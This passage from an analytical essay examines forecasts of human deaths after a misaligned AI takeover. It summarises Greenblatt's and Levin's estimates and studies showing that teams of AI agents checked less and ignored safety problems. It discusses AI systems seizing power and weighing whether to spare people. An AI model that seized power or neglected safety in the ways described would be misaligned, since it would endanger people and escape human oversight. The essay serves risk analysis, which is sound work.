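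The forecast also assumes a takeover, which probably wouldn't happen unless training had failed in some important way. We should therefore expect a system that has taken over to be less kind than the average system that developers train. How much less kind depends on whether a system can be ruthless about power and still mildly fond of people, as many human conquerors were of animals.

### Teams of AI agents

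The people in Bonn let more mice die when they were in groups of eight than when they were alone. Researchers have started to find something similar in AI models. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, studied teams of AI agents, each trained to behave well. On software and consulting tasks, the teams acted less safely than single agents, and much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them to others. Making one agent responsible for safety reliably helped, but letting the agents talk in a group or criticize each other's work didn't.

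This fits the human experiments on being pivotal, and it suggests that five AI systems who each cared a little about people might protect them less well than one would. It also suggests a remedy, putting a single system in charge of people's safety. The researchers chose that remedy in these experiments, but a group of AI systems would have to want it before using it.

*Worse Together* (2026) compared a single coordinator with separate agents that each worked for a different user. Across four simulated settings, the separate agents often did worse, partly because some stopped participating or left work unfinished, and some requests never reached the agent that needed them. The gap varied with the model and the setting, and sometimes the separate agents did better. These are mostly failures of competence, which much more capable systems might avoid. Neither paper included a weaker party that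 most of the agents would have gained by harming, so neither tested whether one agent's faint concern for such a party would still affect a group decision.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems take over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that about 50% of people would die on average. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. His forecast is useful mainly because he shows how he reached it.

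He starts from the claim that once AI systems had all the power, their factories and power plants would kill everyone unless the systems had some motive to prevent it. He thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a small motive. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the chance that they have a motive and it is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. He then raises this slightly, because he sees perhaps a 30% chance that the systems would care much more and give up over a thousandth of their resources.

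A small motive to keep people alive could fail in several ways. The systems might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered greatly to them, or they might never get round to such a minor goal, as human organizations often don't. The failure most relevant to a group of systems is an industrial race. If several systems were competing and couldn't agree to slow down, and keeping people alive took a substantial fraction of any one system's resources, a small motive would not be enough. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The five-system model leaves it out by assuming the systems have already reached an agreement.

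Greenblatt adds two other causes of death, which the table shows with the first.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AI systems want to kill or transform people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to about 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

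The 85% affects the result more than any other number. It is the chance that AI systems have any motive to spare people, though readers often mistake it for the chance that the systems care about humans. It includes cases where they spare people because someone else would reward them for it, such as aliens they might meet later, and deals with civilizations too distant to contact, where each side does what it expects the other would want in return. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%, and gave only 1% to preferences from training. With 12% in place of 85%, and the same 15% chance that the motive fails, industry would kill most people about 90% of the time.

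The distortion argument would also change the result. In Redwood Research's notes, people count as dead if AI systems change them into very different people without their consent. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because he expects AI systems that reflected on their values to drop such specific wishes about the people now alive. Soares and Yudkowsky think most kinds of slight caring would lead to something like this. If half of the motives in the 85% led to such changes, the chance of a motive that works and spares people as they are would fall from about 72% to 36%.

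In 2023, Greenblatt put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about a third. He later lowered his estimate of the chance that more than 99% of people would die from 50% to about 20%.

### Levin's estimate

John Clark Levin, another writer on AI risk, responded to Greenblatt in 2026 with a much gloomier forecast. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligent AI wipes out humanity or leaves a tiny number of people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From this he calculates that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That figure follows if the 63% includes no takeovers and the outcomes in the 8% group kill half of all people on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 89%.

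| Forecast, given a takeover | Extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (2025) | About 25% | About 50% |
| Levin (2026) | About 78%, including a few survivors in a "zoo" | About 89% |

Levin expects that either few people would die or nearly everyone would. He argues that people would fight if they saw the oceans were about to boil, so AI systems would either lose or have to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage in a crisis until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI system would carefully work out how many galaxies it would lose by sparing people. Current models that defy their users often seem confused or erratic, and a more powerful system might kill everyone even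 if doing so damaged its own interests and put it in danger.

The point about erratic behaviour is strong, because nearly every hopeful argument depends on the systems acting sensibly on their weak preferences. The point about resistance is persuasive only while people still have armies and factories. Christiano thought that once AI systems have all the power, they could make people harmless using far less than a trillionth of their resources, and would gain almost nothing by killing them.

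The airliner comparison is a poor match for what happened to wild animals. Human expansion reduced the number of large wild animals by more than 90%, but many of the species survived, and gorillas and wolves have spent centuries somewhere between safety and extinction. These species survived partly because humans were slow and never tried to exterminate them everywhere. AI systems might be much faster, which would make Levin's forecast more likely, but for it to come true they would also have to want everyone dead or not care who got in the way.
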